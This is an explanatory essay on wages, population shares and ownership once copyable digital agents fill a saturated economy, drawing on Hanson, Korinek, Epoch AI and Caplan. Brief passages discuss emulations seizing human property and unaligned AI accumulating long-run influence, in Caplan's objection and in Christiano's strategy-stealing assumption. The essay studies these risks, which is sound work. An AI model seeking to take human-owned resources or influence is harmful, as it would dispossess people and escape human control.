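# Copying digital agents and the human share after economic growth stops

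## The question and the terms it needs

A digital agent is a computer program that completes work with little or no human direction. Like any program, it can run on many machines at once. If digital agents come to do most of the jobs that people do, their numbers could rise as fast as somebody pays for more computers, while human numbers rise only as fast as people have and raise children. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what such a population would earn, who would own what, and how humans would fare. Most of that argument concerns a period of fast growth, and a smaller part concerns what happens after no unused resources remain and the economy has stopped growing. The shares of the world held by humans and digital agents might then settle, or they might keep shifting.

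There are two kinds of digital agent in this literature. An emulation, also called an upload or an em, is software that models a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Other agents, such as the AI systems that companies now train on large bodies of text, are not modeled on any particular person's brain. The difference matters little for most purposes, because copying works the same way for both.

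Here, a copy is any running instance of a digital agent, including the original. A file on a disk does not count, since it does no work and takes almost no resources to store. All the copies that descend from one original agent form a lineage. A copy's running cost is the cost of the hardware, energy and upkeep it needs per unit of time, much like the cost of food and shelter for a person. A copy that earns less than its running cost keeps running only if somebody subsidises it.

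### How copying differs from having children

A human worker takes about twenty years to produce, counting pregnancy, upbringing and schooling. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, an essay in moral philosophy, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that exact reproduction is one of the most basic features of software and needs only hardware. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for making it, and the price of a given amount of computing has fallen enormously over the decades. The population of digital agents could therefore grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries.

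Suppose, for illustration, that a lineage of digital agents doubled every month. After thirty doublings, or two and a half years, one copy would have become just over a billion. A human population that doubled every twenty-five years, which is fast for humans, would need 750 years for the same thirty doublings. The real pace of copying would depend on how quickly factories could make machines and power stations could supply them, and on whether each new copy found work that covered its cost.

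Copying differs from human reproduction in inheritance as much as in speed. A child receives a mixture of two parents' genes, learns from many other people, and often ends up with different skills and values from its parents. A copy starts with the skills and values of the original agent nearly intact, and diverges only as it gains its own experience. Partly for this reason, Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected evolution to become a strong force in human affairs again. The relevant process is selection, meaning change in the shares of lineages caused by inherited differences in how fast they multiply or how long they last.

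Copies are also easier to replace than people. An operator who deletes one can immediately start a mature copy of the newest edition on the same machine, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make such replacement frequent. The number of agents can therefore stay constant while their composition changes quickly.

Copies also cost money to run. Shulman and Bostrom think the hardware for a digital mind will likely come to cost far less than supporting a human brain and body. In their hypothetical case, the energy that sustains one person for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, so one person's energy would run 120 copies. Nobody had measured such a ratio for agents equal to humans, since none existed when they wrote. But the direction matters even without a measured ratio, because if a copy costs less to run than a person costs to support, a wage that covers the copy's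 running costs may be too low for a person to live on.

A count of running copies is harder to interpret than a count of people. A copy on faster hardware does more thinking per day and costs more, so the same budget might run one fast copy or several slow ones. It is also unsettled whether an exact duplicate is a new person or the same person in two places.

### Malthus's mechanism

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that population, if nothing checks it, grows faster than the food supply. When good harvests or a better plough raise incomes, people marry earlier and more of their children survive. More people then work the same amount of land, and each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so wages fall until they just cover subsistence. At that point births only replace deaths, and economists call this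 the Malthusian equilibrium. An improvement in farming therefore eventually increases the population but leaves the typical labourer no better off.

Korinek (2024) writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that during the long era before industry, the population could grow but the supply of land could not, so land was the most valuable thing to own and an additional person was dispensable from a purely economic point of view. Landowners collected the resource rent, which is the income that goes to the owner of an input whose total supply nobody can increase.

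The prediction then stopped holding in the richer countries. Korinek reports that output in advanced economies has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Labour became the scarce input, and its pay rose along with output. Bostrom (2009) says Malthus and his later followers were wrong because the economy grew faster, and population more slowly, than they had expected. When Bostrom wrote, world population was growing by just over 1 per cent a year, while the world economy had grown by about 3 per cent a year over three decades. Income per head therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year, enough to double every thirty-five years. Fertility had meanwhile fallen sharply in the countries where people could best afford children, which would have surprised Malthus.

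None of this shows that the mechanism is wrong. It needs an input that nobody can increase and a population that expands whenever expansion is profitable. For two centuries technology kept raising what the fixed input could yield, and human families, limited by biology and mostly wanting few children, did not expand fast enough to use up the gain. Digital agents would remove the limit on population, since their numbers could keep pace with the economy, and the end of growth would stop the rise in what the fixed input yields. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if production of digital minds continues until their pay only just covers the cost of one more, wages could fall towards the subsistence level of machines as natural resources become the limit.

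### Saturation

Saturation is the state in which all accessible resources are in use and technology no longer improves, so total output is constant. Both conditions are necessary, because an economy can still grow if its technology improves or it gains access to new resources.

A resource is fixed only if nobody can make more of it, so Korinek asks which inputs people or machines can reproduce. An advanced AI chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, partly because few factories could make one, but he is certain that the same computing power will be much cheaper within a few years. Chips and robots are therefore scarce only temporarily. The supply of land on Earth is permanently limited, though builders can put up skyscrapers and machines may some day settle elsewhere. Energy and raw materials are limited too, and better technology would let people convert one into the other as needed. Korinek suggests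 that matter, or equivalently energy, may eventually be the only input in the universe that nothing can reproduce. At saturation, the fixed resources set the size of the economy.

Saturation is a premise of the question, not a forecast, but there is a case for taking it seriously. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that growth cannot continue at its present rate for even another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not hold enough atoms. At 2 per cent a year, output would multiply by roughly 10 to the power 86 in that time. The galaxy contains at most about 10 to the power 70 atoms, so each atom would have to support many trillions of economies the size of today's. In the same post, he lists three ways the present pattern could break: growth could slow or end, it could speed up until it reached its limits, or a disaster could level the economy. Either of the first two might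 lead to saturation. The argument puts an outer limit on growth but does not predict when growth will end.

While output stays constant, machines still wear out and owners replace them, copies end and others begin, and people die and leave estates. The number of agents can also change, because the same flow of energy can run a few fast copies or many slow ones.

### Three shares, and a village

Talk of humans "losing their share" conflates three quantities that can change separately. A group's headcount share is its fraction of all agents, human and digital. Its income share is the fraction of total output it receives as wages, rent or payments from the state. Its ownership share is the fraction of the fixed resource it legally owns or effectively controls.

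A village example shows how they can diverge. Ten families, with fifty members in total, own all the land, and a thousand labourers work it. The harvest is 3,000 sacks of grain a year. Each labourer earns one and a half sacks, and the families keep the other 1,500. Now the number of labourers doubles while the number of family members stays the same. The harvest grows but does not double, and competition for work pushes the wage down. How far the wage falls depends on how much useful work there is for the newcomers. The figures below are invented and follow from two different assumptions about how much there is.

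| | Before | After, if the newcomers find little to do | After, if they find plenty to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harvest (sacks) | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Wage per labourer (sacks) | 1.5 | about 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Families' income (sacks) | 1,500 | about 2,670 | 1,800 |
| Families' headcount share | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Families' income share | 50% | 67% | 41% |
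| Families' ownership share | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In both cases, the families' share of the village population has halved and their share of the land has not changed. Their share of the harvest has risen in one case and fallen in the other, but even where it fell they eat better than before, because the harvest grew. Looking only at the headcount would suggest that the families were on the way out, and looking only at land ownership would miss the changes in population and harvest.

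The register can also be a poor guide to who owns the land. If the labourers stopped paying rent and no court would make them pay, the families would keep their titles but lose the land in practice, so the definition of ownership includes effective control. Two thousand labourers with votes could also tax the rent or divide up the estates. These outcomes may become more likely as the number of labourers grows, but the doubling alone does not cause them.

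In the digital case, the copies correspond to the labourers, and the humans who own land, energy or the firms that hold them correspond to the ten families. The comparison is loose in two ways. Many humans own very little, and a human with nothing to sell but labour is in the position of a labourer whose wage has just dropped. A copy may also be somebody's property, in which case its earnings go to its owner, so humans could receive most of the income even if they were a tiny fraction of the agents.

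### What the evidence has to settle

The village was still growing, and while a total grows, a group can lose share and still gain wealth. An owner whose portion of the economy falls from 10 per cent to 6 while the economy doubles from 100 units to 200 goes from 10 units to 12. If the economy then stays at 200 permanently, a further fall from 6 per cent to 5 takes the owner back to 10. After saturation, when one group's share of income or ownership rises, another group loses in absolute terms. The human share of headcount, however, can fall without any human losing anything, if the same energy comes to run a larger number of smaller or slower copies.

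Do the shares keep changing once the totals are constant? Whatever changed them during growth might stop because there is no spare hardware to copy agents onto. Or it might continue through replacement, with copies of one lineage taking over machines that used to run another's.

If shares keep changing after growth stops, which shares change? Copying alone can change population shares, but a fixed resource changes hands only when somebody sells it, gives it away, taxes it or takes it. Population and resource shares may still be connected. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a larger digital population has a stronger collective claim on resources, and that Malthusian population growth would make the demand for transfer payments effectively insatiable.

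The remaining question is whether, once total wealth stops rising, a human who never copies loses resources or only becomes a smaller fraction of the population. Hanson advised such people to get used to the idea of leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage", but he was writing about an economy whose total wealth was still rising.

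## Economic models of wages when workers can be copied

Whether the human share of the total population, counting copies, keeps falling depends on what limits the number of copies, and economists have studied that limit through wages. As long as copies earn more than they cost to run, somebody can profit by starting another. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences, beginning with a single worker who must decide whether to let somebody copy her.

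### A lawyer and her copies

Hanson imagines an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and does not much mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which it would if its wages, plus interest on any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living.

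If lawyers earn well above that minimum, an investor or the original can lend the copy the price of a new machine, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages. Human parents usually cannot finance a child this way, because no lender can count on collecting from the child's pay twenty years later.

The lawyer may also enjoy the company of her copies, or resent the competition. Given all this, she has a lowest expected income at which she will agree to another copy. Other emulations have their own thresholds, and many refuse altogether. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers earn 100 a year. Most emulations will not copy themselves for less than 90, but one will do it for as little as 50 and another for as little as 20. Once the wage drops below 90, only those two lineages keep growing. Below 50 only one does, and it grows until lawyers earn about 20. The refusals don't affect the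 final wage, because a single willing lineage can supply as many lawyers as the market will take. Many of the lawyers who would not copy themselves at that wage lose their work even though the profession has grown, and copies of one person now make up a large part of it.

Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing emulations that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. He also expects delays, because newcomers learn most jobs by watching co-workers, early emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers sooner than janitors, and a large family of near-identical workers might do badly in trades that reward fresh ideas. Trades in which no emulation is trained are only a little safer, because lenders will pay for copies to learn a trade if its wage exceeds some emulation's threshold by more than the cost of learning it.

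Copying can stop at either of two limits. It reaches what Hanson calls a values limit when almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. It reaches a subsistence limit when workers cannot make ends meet on less. The subsistence wage can be higher than bare survival requires, because workers with a lower standard of living may also be less productive. At the limit, lowering their standard of living further would reduce their output, and therefore their pay, so much that they could not afford even the lower standard. Few people who would make productive emulations today would work at a subsistence wage, so with present-day values copying would reach the values limit first. Hanson expects selection to shift values until wages are much closer to subsistence.

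### Deriving the equilibrium

A small model turns this mechanism into numbers. Let R be the amount of the fixed resource, N the number of copies at work, and A the level of technology. Output is

Y = A·R^a·N^(1−a),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Doubling the resource and the copies together doubles output, while doubling the copies alone raises it by less.

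An employer gains by taking on another copy as long as the copy adds more to output than it costs. Competition between employers therefore brings the wage to the amount that the last copy adds, which is the derivative of Y with respect to N:

w = (1−a)·A·R^a·N^(−a).

The wage falls as N rises. Investors add copies while w is above the running cost c, and they let copies lapse when w is below it. The number settles where w = c, which gives

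N = R·((1−a)·A/c)^(1/a).

Here c covers everything a copy needs, including interest on the loan used to buy its hardware. With R = 1, a = 0.5 and A = 200, the wage is 100 divided by the square root of the number of copies.

| Copies | Wage per copy | Output | Total wages | Resource rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
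| 40,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If the running cost is 1, copying stops at 10,000 copies. Output is 20,000. The copies earn 10,000 of that and spend it all on running costs. The other 10,000 is rent for the resource's owner, whom the model doesn't specify. If better hardware then cuts the running cost to 0.5, investors can profit from copying again, and the number of copies rises to 40,000. Output and rent double, while each copy earns half as much as before.

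If the population also includes 100 humans who live on other income and never copy themselves, they make up half of it when there are 100 copies, 3.8 per cent when there are 2,500, and 1 per cent when there are 10,000. The cheaper hardware reduces their share to a quarter of 1 per cent. The share falls in these cases because investors have not yet made all the profitable copies, or because the running cost has fallen. If A, R and c stay constant, any copy after the ten-thousandth would lose money, so the number of copies stops growing and the human share of the population stops falling. If operators ran 14,400 copies, the wage would be 0.83, below the running cost, and they would let some copies lapse. Copies of one lineage may still replace copies of another, but that does not change the human percentage.

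This result requires only that the wage fall as copies crowd onto a fixed resource and eventually drop below running cost, so it doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas form. That form does hold the shares of wages and rent constant at 1−a and a. Under other assumptions, the owner's share could grow or shrink as copies multiply, as it did in the two versions of the village.

The result also assumes that owners run only copies whose wages cover their running costs. An owner who likes having many copies could spend rent on running more of them at a loss. In the example, the economy could support up to 40,000 copies at a running cost of 1. Each would earn a wage of 0.5 and receive another 0.5 from rent, leaving nothing for anybody else. The human share of headcount could therefore keep falling after wages had reached running cost, if owners spent more of their rent on copies. It could not fall forever,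 because constant output limits the number of copies.

### Wages that follow the price of computers

The 1994 essay did not explain why machines had raised wages for two centuries if they were going to lower them later. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* answers this with a standard growth model in which people and machines fill different jobs. Each job done well makes the other jobs more valuable, so while computers are expensive and do only a few jobs, they raise the pay of the people who do the rest. But a computer can also replace a person in a job, and computers take over more jobs as they get cheaper.

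Once machines can replace people in most work, the price of computers determines the wage. Investors need a machine to earn the interest on its price plus the amount by which that price is falling. A person who competes with the machine has to accept the same pay. If the interest rate is constant and computer prices halve every two years, wages also halve every two years. Hanson notes that wages might well fall below what a human needs to live on, if machines cost less than that to keep running.

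Total output meanwhile grows much faster in Hanson's model once manufacturers can produce labour in the form of intelligent machines. He assumes that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent. Without intelligent machines, the world economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, and with no other change, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in 18 months.

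Hanson built the model to study steady growth, but his growth equation also covers the case in which progress stops. When general technology and computer prices are both constant, the equation gives zero growth, and the wage stays equal to the interest on the price of a machine. This interest is a simpler version of the running cost c in the small model, because Hanson leaves out energy and wear.

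The conclusion about human wages is less robust than the one about growth. Hanson considers a variation in which customers insist on human service for some purposes, perhaps because it confers status. If such jobs account for 5 per cent of output, the economy doubles in 27 months instead of 18, and human wages rise with world output even after machines do almost everything else.

### Estimates in *The Age of Em*

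*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of emulations. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and utilities needed to run an emulation by the time 1,000 people have become emulations who compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available.

In the example, raising the wage from 1 to 4 would cut the number of copies from 10,000 to 625 and output from 20,000 to 5,000. Training accounts for part of the difference between the two wages. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the wage for a job into the cost of running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. Training a lawyer is expensive, but the cost per copy is almost nothing when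 a million copies share it.

Employers would also try to use less hardware per hour of work. A digital worker that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a machine all day, while a copy that ends after eight hours of work needs it for a third of the time. Hanson told io9 that this saving was big enough that most emulation workers would be such short-lived copies.

Cheap copying also removes the wage premium for scarce talent. If employers can have as many copies of an excellent lawyer as they like, they no longer pay extra for the excellence, and they hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. In a passage from his book reproduced on the economics site Econlib, Hanson says his wage forecast assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

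### Models with a scarce resource

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens when machines can do every task that people do, an ability Korinek calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The paper divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, automation spreads up the ranking. The model treats machines as capital, which households accumulate by saving, rather than as people.

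In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. Automation lowers wages by leaving human workers with fewer tasks, while more capital raises them by making the remaining human work relatively scarcer. The four scenarios they simulate differ in how many tasks machines cannot do, and for how long.

| Scenario | Assumption | Output | Wages |
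|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always remain human, though 1 per cent of those left become automatable each year | Grows by about 2 per cent a year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Eventually grows by 18 per cent a year | Rise a little, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Reaches fast growth sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
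| Bout of automation | Machines learn many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows throughout | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, their formulas give a wage that starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls to 0.5 once machines can do everything. It falls no further because these scenarios contain no fixed resource, so each additional worker or machine adds the same amount of output however many there are already.

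The outcome is worse for workers when the model includes an input that nobody can increase, which Korinek and Suh label M for minerals or matter. When they give it a tenth of output and rerun the business-as-usual scenario, in which wages had risen forever, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, human labour is no scarcer than capital. The capital stock eventually levels off, because another machine would earn too little to compensate savers for waiting and to replace what wears out. A worker and a unit of capital then each earn just enough to cover both, which is 0.14 units of output a year with the values from the other simulations (0.04 for waiting plus 0.10 for wear).

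This is the condition w = c again, with N counting people and machines together and c equal to the cost of waiting plus wear. Korinek and Suh's model of saving and investment therefore leads to the same halt as copying does in the small model. They derive it for the case in which the share of tasks left to humans shrinks towards zero. The proof would not apply if a society permanently reserved some tasks for people, such as those of priests and judges. In a separate exercise without the fixed resource, Korinek and Suh show that enough reserved jobs can keep wages growing. In another variant, machines automate research, and the resulting explosive growth raises wages too, but only while technology can go on improving, which saturation rules out.

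Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts more weight on the end of technical progress. The essay uses a Cobb-Douglas economy with labour, capital and land. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, thinks wages could rise or fall in the near term. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job, so wages might fall as AI workers multiply much faster than the railways, roads and factories they use. But AI workers might also speed up research enough to raise everybody's productivity, as happened after the Industrial Revolution.

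Epoch AI does not expect the second effect to last, because productivity, like output in Karnofsky's argument, cannot grow forever in a finite universe. As technology approaches its physical limits, land and energy constrain output, and adding workers lowers the wage even if capital grows at the same rate. The wage can then fall to the energy cost of an AI worker. In Epoch AI's example, land that grows food can also house computers, so a large AI population bids up its price until a human worker's wage no longer buys enough to eat.

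The essay puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These estimates are a personal guess, not derived from the equations, and they allow for regulations that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. They cover only wages. Epoch AI is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people may live on investments, public benefits or charity.

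A common reply to such forecasts is that humans would always have some useful work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to do. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that the principle doesn't guarantee a gain large enough to live on. Korinek gives the example of horses, which have always had a comparative advantage over humans in something but still lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine.

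### Caplan's criticisms

Bryan Caplan, an economist and friendly critic of Hanson's, accepts much of the wage argument. After a conversation with Hanson, he reported on Econlib (2011) that they had reached nearly complete agreement. Both expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but expected humans to live far above subsistence because they would own land, capital and robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought population growth made people richer. On Econlib in 2016, Caplan criticized Hanson's *The Age of Em* on several other points, and Hanson answered most of them.

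Caplan objects most angrily to the speed of growth in Hanson's book, where the world economy doubles about once a month. He thinks zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources would slow growth drastically, and he gives monthly doubling a probability of one in a million even if emulations arrive. Hanson replies that one could have raised the same objection before farming or industry, and that the obstacles delayed those eras without preventing them. Caplan's scepticism seems reasonable as a view of how long the transition would take. But bottlenecks that delay new hardware would only keep wages above running cost for longer. They would not change the equilibrium, where copying stops being profitable.

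Caplan's remark about which people would become emulations supports Hanson's conclusion about wages, although he meant it as a criticism. On Econlib he asks why employers would not mostly copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Such workers would have very low thresholds. Caplan also doubts that their lives would be pleasant. Employers who owned their emulations could threaten them with pain, as Stalin threatened his nuclear scientists, and would know each copy's abilities well enough to set quotas it could just meet. Hanson answers that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work, and that the most productive people alive today do not work that way. He told io9 that slavery also brings owners little profit when wages are already near subsistence. This disagreement matters little for the number of copies, because an owner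 would run a slave as long as its output covered its cost, just as an employer would hire a free worker. The number would change only if terror made copies more productive or cheaper to run.

The objection most relevant to the period after growth stops is that emulations might steal human property. Hanson hopes that they would respect it because they would depend on the same laws and financial markets as humans. Caplan replies that emulations would run so fast that they would live through millennia in one calendar year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing what humans own, he calculates, the chance over a calendar year, or roughly a hundred generations, would be around 40 per cent. Hanson does not dispute the arithmetic, but says that he offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he can say little about what would follow his era, which would last only a year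 or two.

The 0.5 per cent is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that the danger is the same for each generation. Caplan expects docile emulations that threaten nobody. But an economy that has stopped growing may last a very long time, and even a small constant danger adds up. At one in ten thousand per calendar year, the cumulative chance passes one half after about 7,000 years. Human ownership would be safe over such periods only if the yearly danger kept shrinking.

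### Lineages that limit their own numbers

If a few lineages supplied all the labour, they could earn more by making fewer copies. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies might decide centrally how many to make, to control prices. In *The Age of Em*, whole lineages, which he calls clans, bargain over wages as units.

In the example with a running cost of 1, a single lineage that supplied every worker would earn the most by running 2,500 copies. The wage would be 2, and the lineage would earn a surplus of 1 on each copy. If several equal lineages each chose how many copies to run, taking the others' numbers as given, the wage would be c/(1−a/n), where n is the number of lineages. This is the model of competing sellers that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. The wage would be 1.33 with two lineages, 1.05 with ten, and 1.0005 with a thousand. Hanson expects most wages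 to go to about 1,000 lineages, so if they could all do the same work, competition would leave them almost no surplus.

Keeping the wage at 2 would therefore take an agreement that every party had a reason to break, since an extra copy would earn almost 2 and cost 1. Hanson suggested that contracts within clans might prevent undercutting. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that many copies would rather work for a cent less than stop running, and that contracts need enforcement. This objection is strong against agreements among strangers but weaker within a lineage whose central office controls the hardware and decides on every copy. Even so, such an office cannot stop other lineages from expanding.

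If an agreement did hold, 100 humans would make up 3.8 per cent of the population instead of 1 per cent. If it broke down centuries after technology had stopped improving, copying would resume and the human share would fall to 1 per cent. Output would also double, so the economy would have been below its maximum output while the agreement lasted.

### Wage floors and reserved jobs

A government could require employers to pay copies at least 2. If it enforced the law everywhere, the law would have the same effect on the number of copies as a perfect agreement. Hanson concedes that minimum wage laws could raise wages, but argues that jurisdictions with such laws would be at a competitive disadvantage, that employers would run hidden copies, and that catching them might require draconian enforcement. In *The Age of Em* he allows that strong global coordination could prevent low wages, but thinks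 it would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

How much a local law would achieve depends on how the fixed resource is divided. Suppose two countries each hold half of it and only one sets a wage floor of 2. The country with the floor runs 1,250 copies and its landowners collect 2,500 in rent, while the other runs 5,000 copies and its landowners collect 5,000. Once technology has stopped improving and borders are fixed, neither country can outgrow the other, so the two can coexist indefinitely. Hanson's argument from competition is therefore strongest while economies are still growing, when a permissive country can soon grow much larger than a strict one. After growth stops, the threats to the floor are landowners who want it repealed and hidden copies.

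Laws can also protect human workers by keeping copies out of certain jobs. Korinek notes that politicians, judges and company officers must currently be natural persons, and that many medical and legal services require a human professional. He expects customers to keep preferring human therapists, athletes and clergy for some time, but thinks many of these protections would weaken as people got used to machines. Where they lasted, human pay would no longer be tied to the running cost of copies. If the owners in the example spent 5 per cent of the 20,000 units of output on services that only humans could provide, and 100 humans provided them, each would earn 10, ten times the wage of a copy. Their pay would depend on the owners continuing to want human service, and would fall if more humans shared the same spending.

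### Agents who refuse, and owners who see no point

Hanson agrees with the objection that most agents would not copy themselves for a bare subsistence wage, but says that most do not have to. He suggested to io9 that some emulations would make themselves free for anyone to copy, ready to do any task. Refusal would hold the wage up only if every capable agent refused, or if somebody could stop the exceptions from copying. An agent's reluctance matters even less where a company owns the agent and decides how many copies to run, because the company would accept any wage that covers the running cost.

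Commenting on Caplan's posts, Bill Woolsey argued that human populations grew in Malthus's world because people want sex and children follow, but that nothing similar pushes anyone to make emulations. He asked why the humans in charge would let the economy fill up with them. Hanson replied on Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy and cooling. This describes the outcome but doesn't quite explain why anyone would make the emulations. Investors would do it for profit. At 2,500 copies in the example, another copy brings in almost 2 and costs 1, so any investor who wants money will add one, even if nobody wants a larger population. Owners could agree to forgo the profit and use the resource in some other way, but they would then face the same temptation to cheat as the lineages.

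## What the models imply for owners who do not copy themselves

The 100 humans in the worked economy lived on other income. Suppose this income is rent from owning 20 per cent of the fixed resource. At a running cost of 1, total rent is 10,000 and they collect 2,000, or 20 each. When the running cost falls to 0.5, total rent doubles and they collect 4,000, or 40 each. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any of the published models.

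| | Running cost 1 | Running cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Human headcount share | about 1% | about 0.25% |
| Human ownership share | 20% | 20% |
| Humans' rent | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Rent per human | 20 | 40 |
| Wage per copy | 1 | 0.5 |

The humans' share of the headcount has fallen by three quarters, their ownership share has not changed, and their income has doubled. This is roughly the "rich but marginalized lineage" that Hanson predicted. He thought the rise in total wealth would let everybody gain by accepting emulations, or at worst by taxing them. After saturation the running cost stops falling, so the humans' income cannot double again. They then live on 20 per cent of a constant rent for as long as they hold 20 per cent of the resource.

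The humans receive an average of 20 each, but individual incomes may differ widely. If ten of the humans own the whole 20 per cent, they receive 200 each, and the other ninety live on gifts, public payments or whatever work customers still want a human to do.

Governments and armies have often taken land from rich minorities. But owners can also lose land peacefully, by selling it.

### Selling titles to cover overspending

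A title to the fixed resource earns rent every year, so it has a price. The rental yield is the yearly rent divided by that price. The whole resource earns 10,000 a year, so at a yield of 2 per cent it would sell for 500,000, and the humans' fifth would sell for 100,000. If the humans spend 2,200 in the first year, 10 per cent more than their rent, they must sell titles worth 200, or 0.2 per cent of their holding. If they keep spending 10 per cent more than their remaining rent, they lose 0.2 per cent of their remaining holding every year.

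Let s be the human ownership share, e the fraction by which humans overspend, and y the rental yield. The price of the resource cancels out, which leaves

ds/dt = −e·y·s, so that s(t) = s(0)·exp(−e·y·t).

The share halves every 0.693/(e·y) years.

| Overspending | Halving time at a 2% yield | Halving time at a 5% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 3,500 years | about 1,400 years |
| 10% | about 350 years | about 140 years |
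| 50% | about 70 years | about 28 years |

If humans spend 10 per cent more than their income and the yield is 2 per cent, their share falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent after about 350 years and to 2 per cent after about 1,150. Their rent falls in proportion. If total rent were growing by 2 per cent a year, their share would fall just as fast, but their rent would still rise by 1.8 per cent a year and they might not notice the loss.

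The formula assumes that the humans cut their spending as their rent shrinks. If they keep spending 2,200 every year, each sale lowers the next year's rent and makes the next sale larger, and they have nothing left after about 120 years. If they spend no more than their rent, e is zero and their share holds indefinitely, however many copies there are. Sales from one human to another also leave the human share unchanged.

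Dividing an inheritance among more heirs can make people poor even if they never sell any of the resource. Suppose the humans spend exactly their rent of 2,000 and share it equally, while their number grows by 1 per cent a year. Income per head halves every 70 years. After 300 years about 2,000 people have an income of 1 each, which is what a copy costs to run and may be much less than a person needs. They are this poor even though they make up about 17 per cent of the population and still own 20 per cent of the resource.

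### Who could buy

The copies cannot buy the humans' titles with wages that only cover their running costs. The buyers must have higher wages or some other income.

The most obvious buyers are the owners of the other 80 per cent of the resource, who might be other people, companies, governments or digital agents that became rich earlier. They can buy only if they spend less than they receive, and at constant output their saving must equal the humans' overspending. If few owners want to save, the price of titles falls and the yield rises until enough of them do, and the higher yield speeds up the erosion.

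Lenders could also buy the titles that humans sell. Part of a copy's running cost is interest on its hardware loan. If that interest came to 0.1 per copy, lenders would receive 1,000 a year from 10,000 copies, and a fifth of that would buy every title the humans put up for sale. The lenders might be human, in which case the copies' interest payments would help keep the resource in human ownership.

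Some digital agents could also save from their pay. A lineage might earn more than its running cost if it has a skill that no other lineage can match, or if it can run on 0.9 when the others need 1. With 1,000 copies, the cheaper lineage could save 100 a year in total and buy half of what the humans sell. Investors would then pay for more of these copies until the wage fell to 0.9 and the surplus disappeared, but the lineage would keep receiving rent from any titles it had bought by then. A temporary advantage in the labour market can therefore lead to permanent ownership, though new advantages should be rare once technology has stopped improving.

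### A one-time advantage

Humans need not lose share to digital owners if they can manage their property equally well. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states a general version of this claim. Under the assumption, whatever strategy an unaligned AI, one that pursues goals people did not intend, could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could follow an equivalent one and gain about as much. Influence here means something flexible, like money or land, that its owner can later put to many uses. For the 100 humans, the equivalent strategy might be to hire an AI adviser that invests as shrewdly as the AI owners do.

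Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. The eleventh is that humans want things besides influence over the distant future, so an agent that cares only about the future can put more of its resources into gaining that influence. He thought this would give such agents a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics, and that a majority could recover the advantage through taxes.

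The drop in the humans' share is one-time because people care partly about the present and partly about the long term, and they compete for lasting influence only with the wealth they set aside for the long term. Suppose the humans decide to enjoy a quarter of their wealth now. They sell a quarter of their titles, spend the proceeds, and manage the rest as carefully as any AI would. Their share drops from 20 per cent to 15 and stays there.

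But people may make that division more than once, because each generation inherits titles and decides again how much to use up. If each one passes on 95 per cent of what it received, less than half remains after fourteen generations, or about 400 years. What remains keeps shrinking toward zero, as in the title-selling formula. The advantage is one-time only if something, such as a trust that forbids sales, stops later generations from repeating the first generation's choice.

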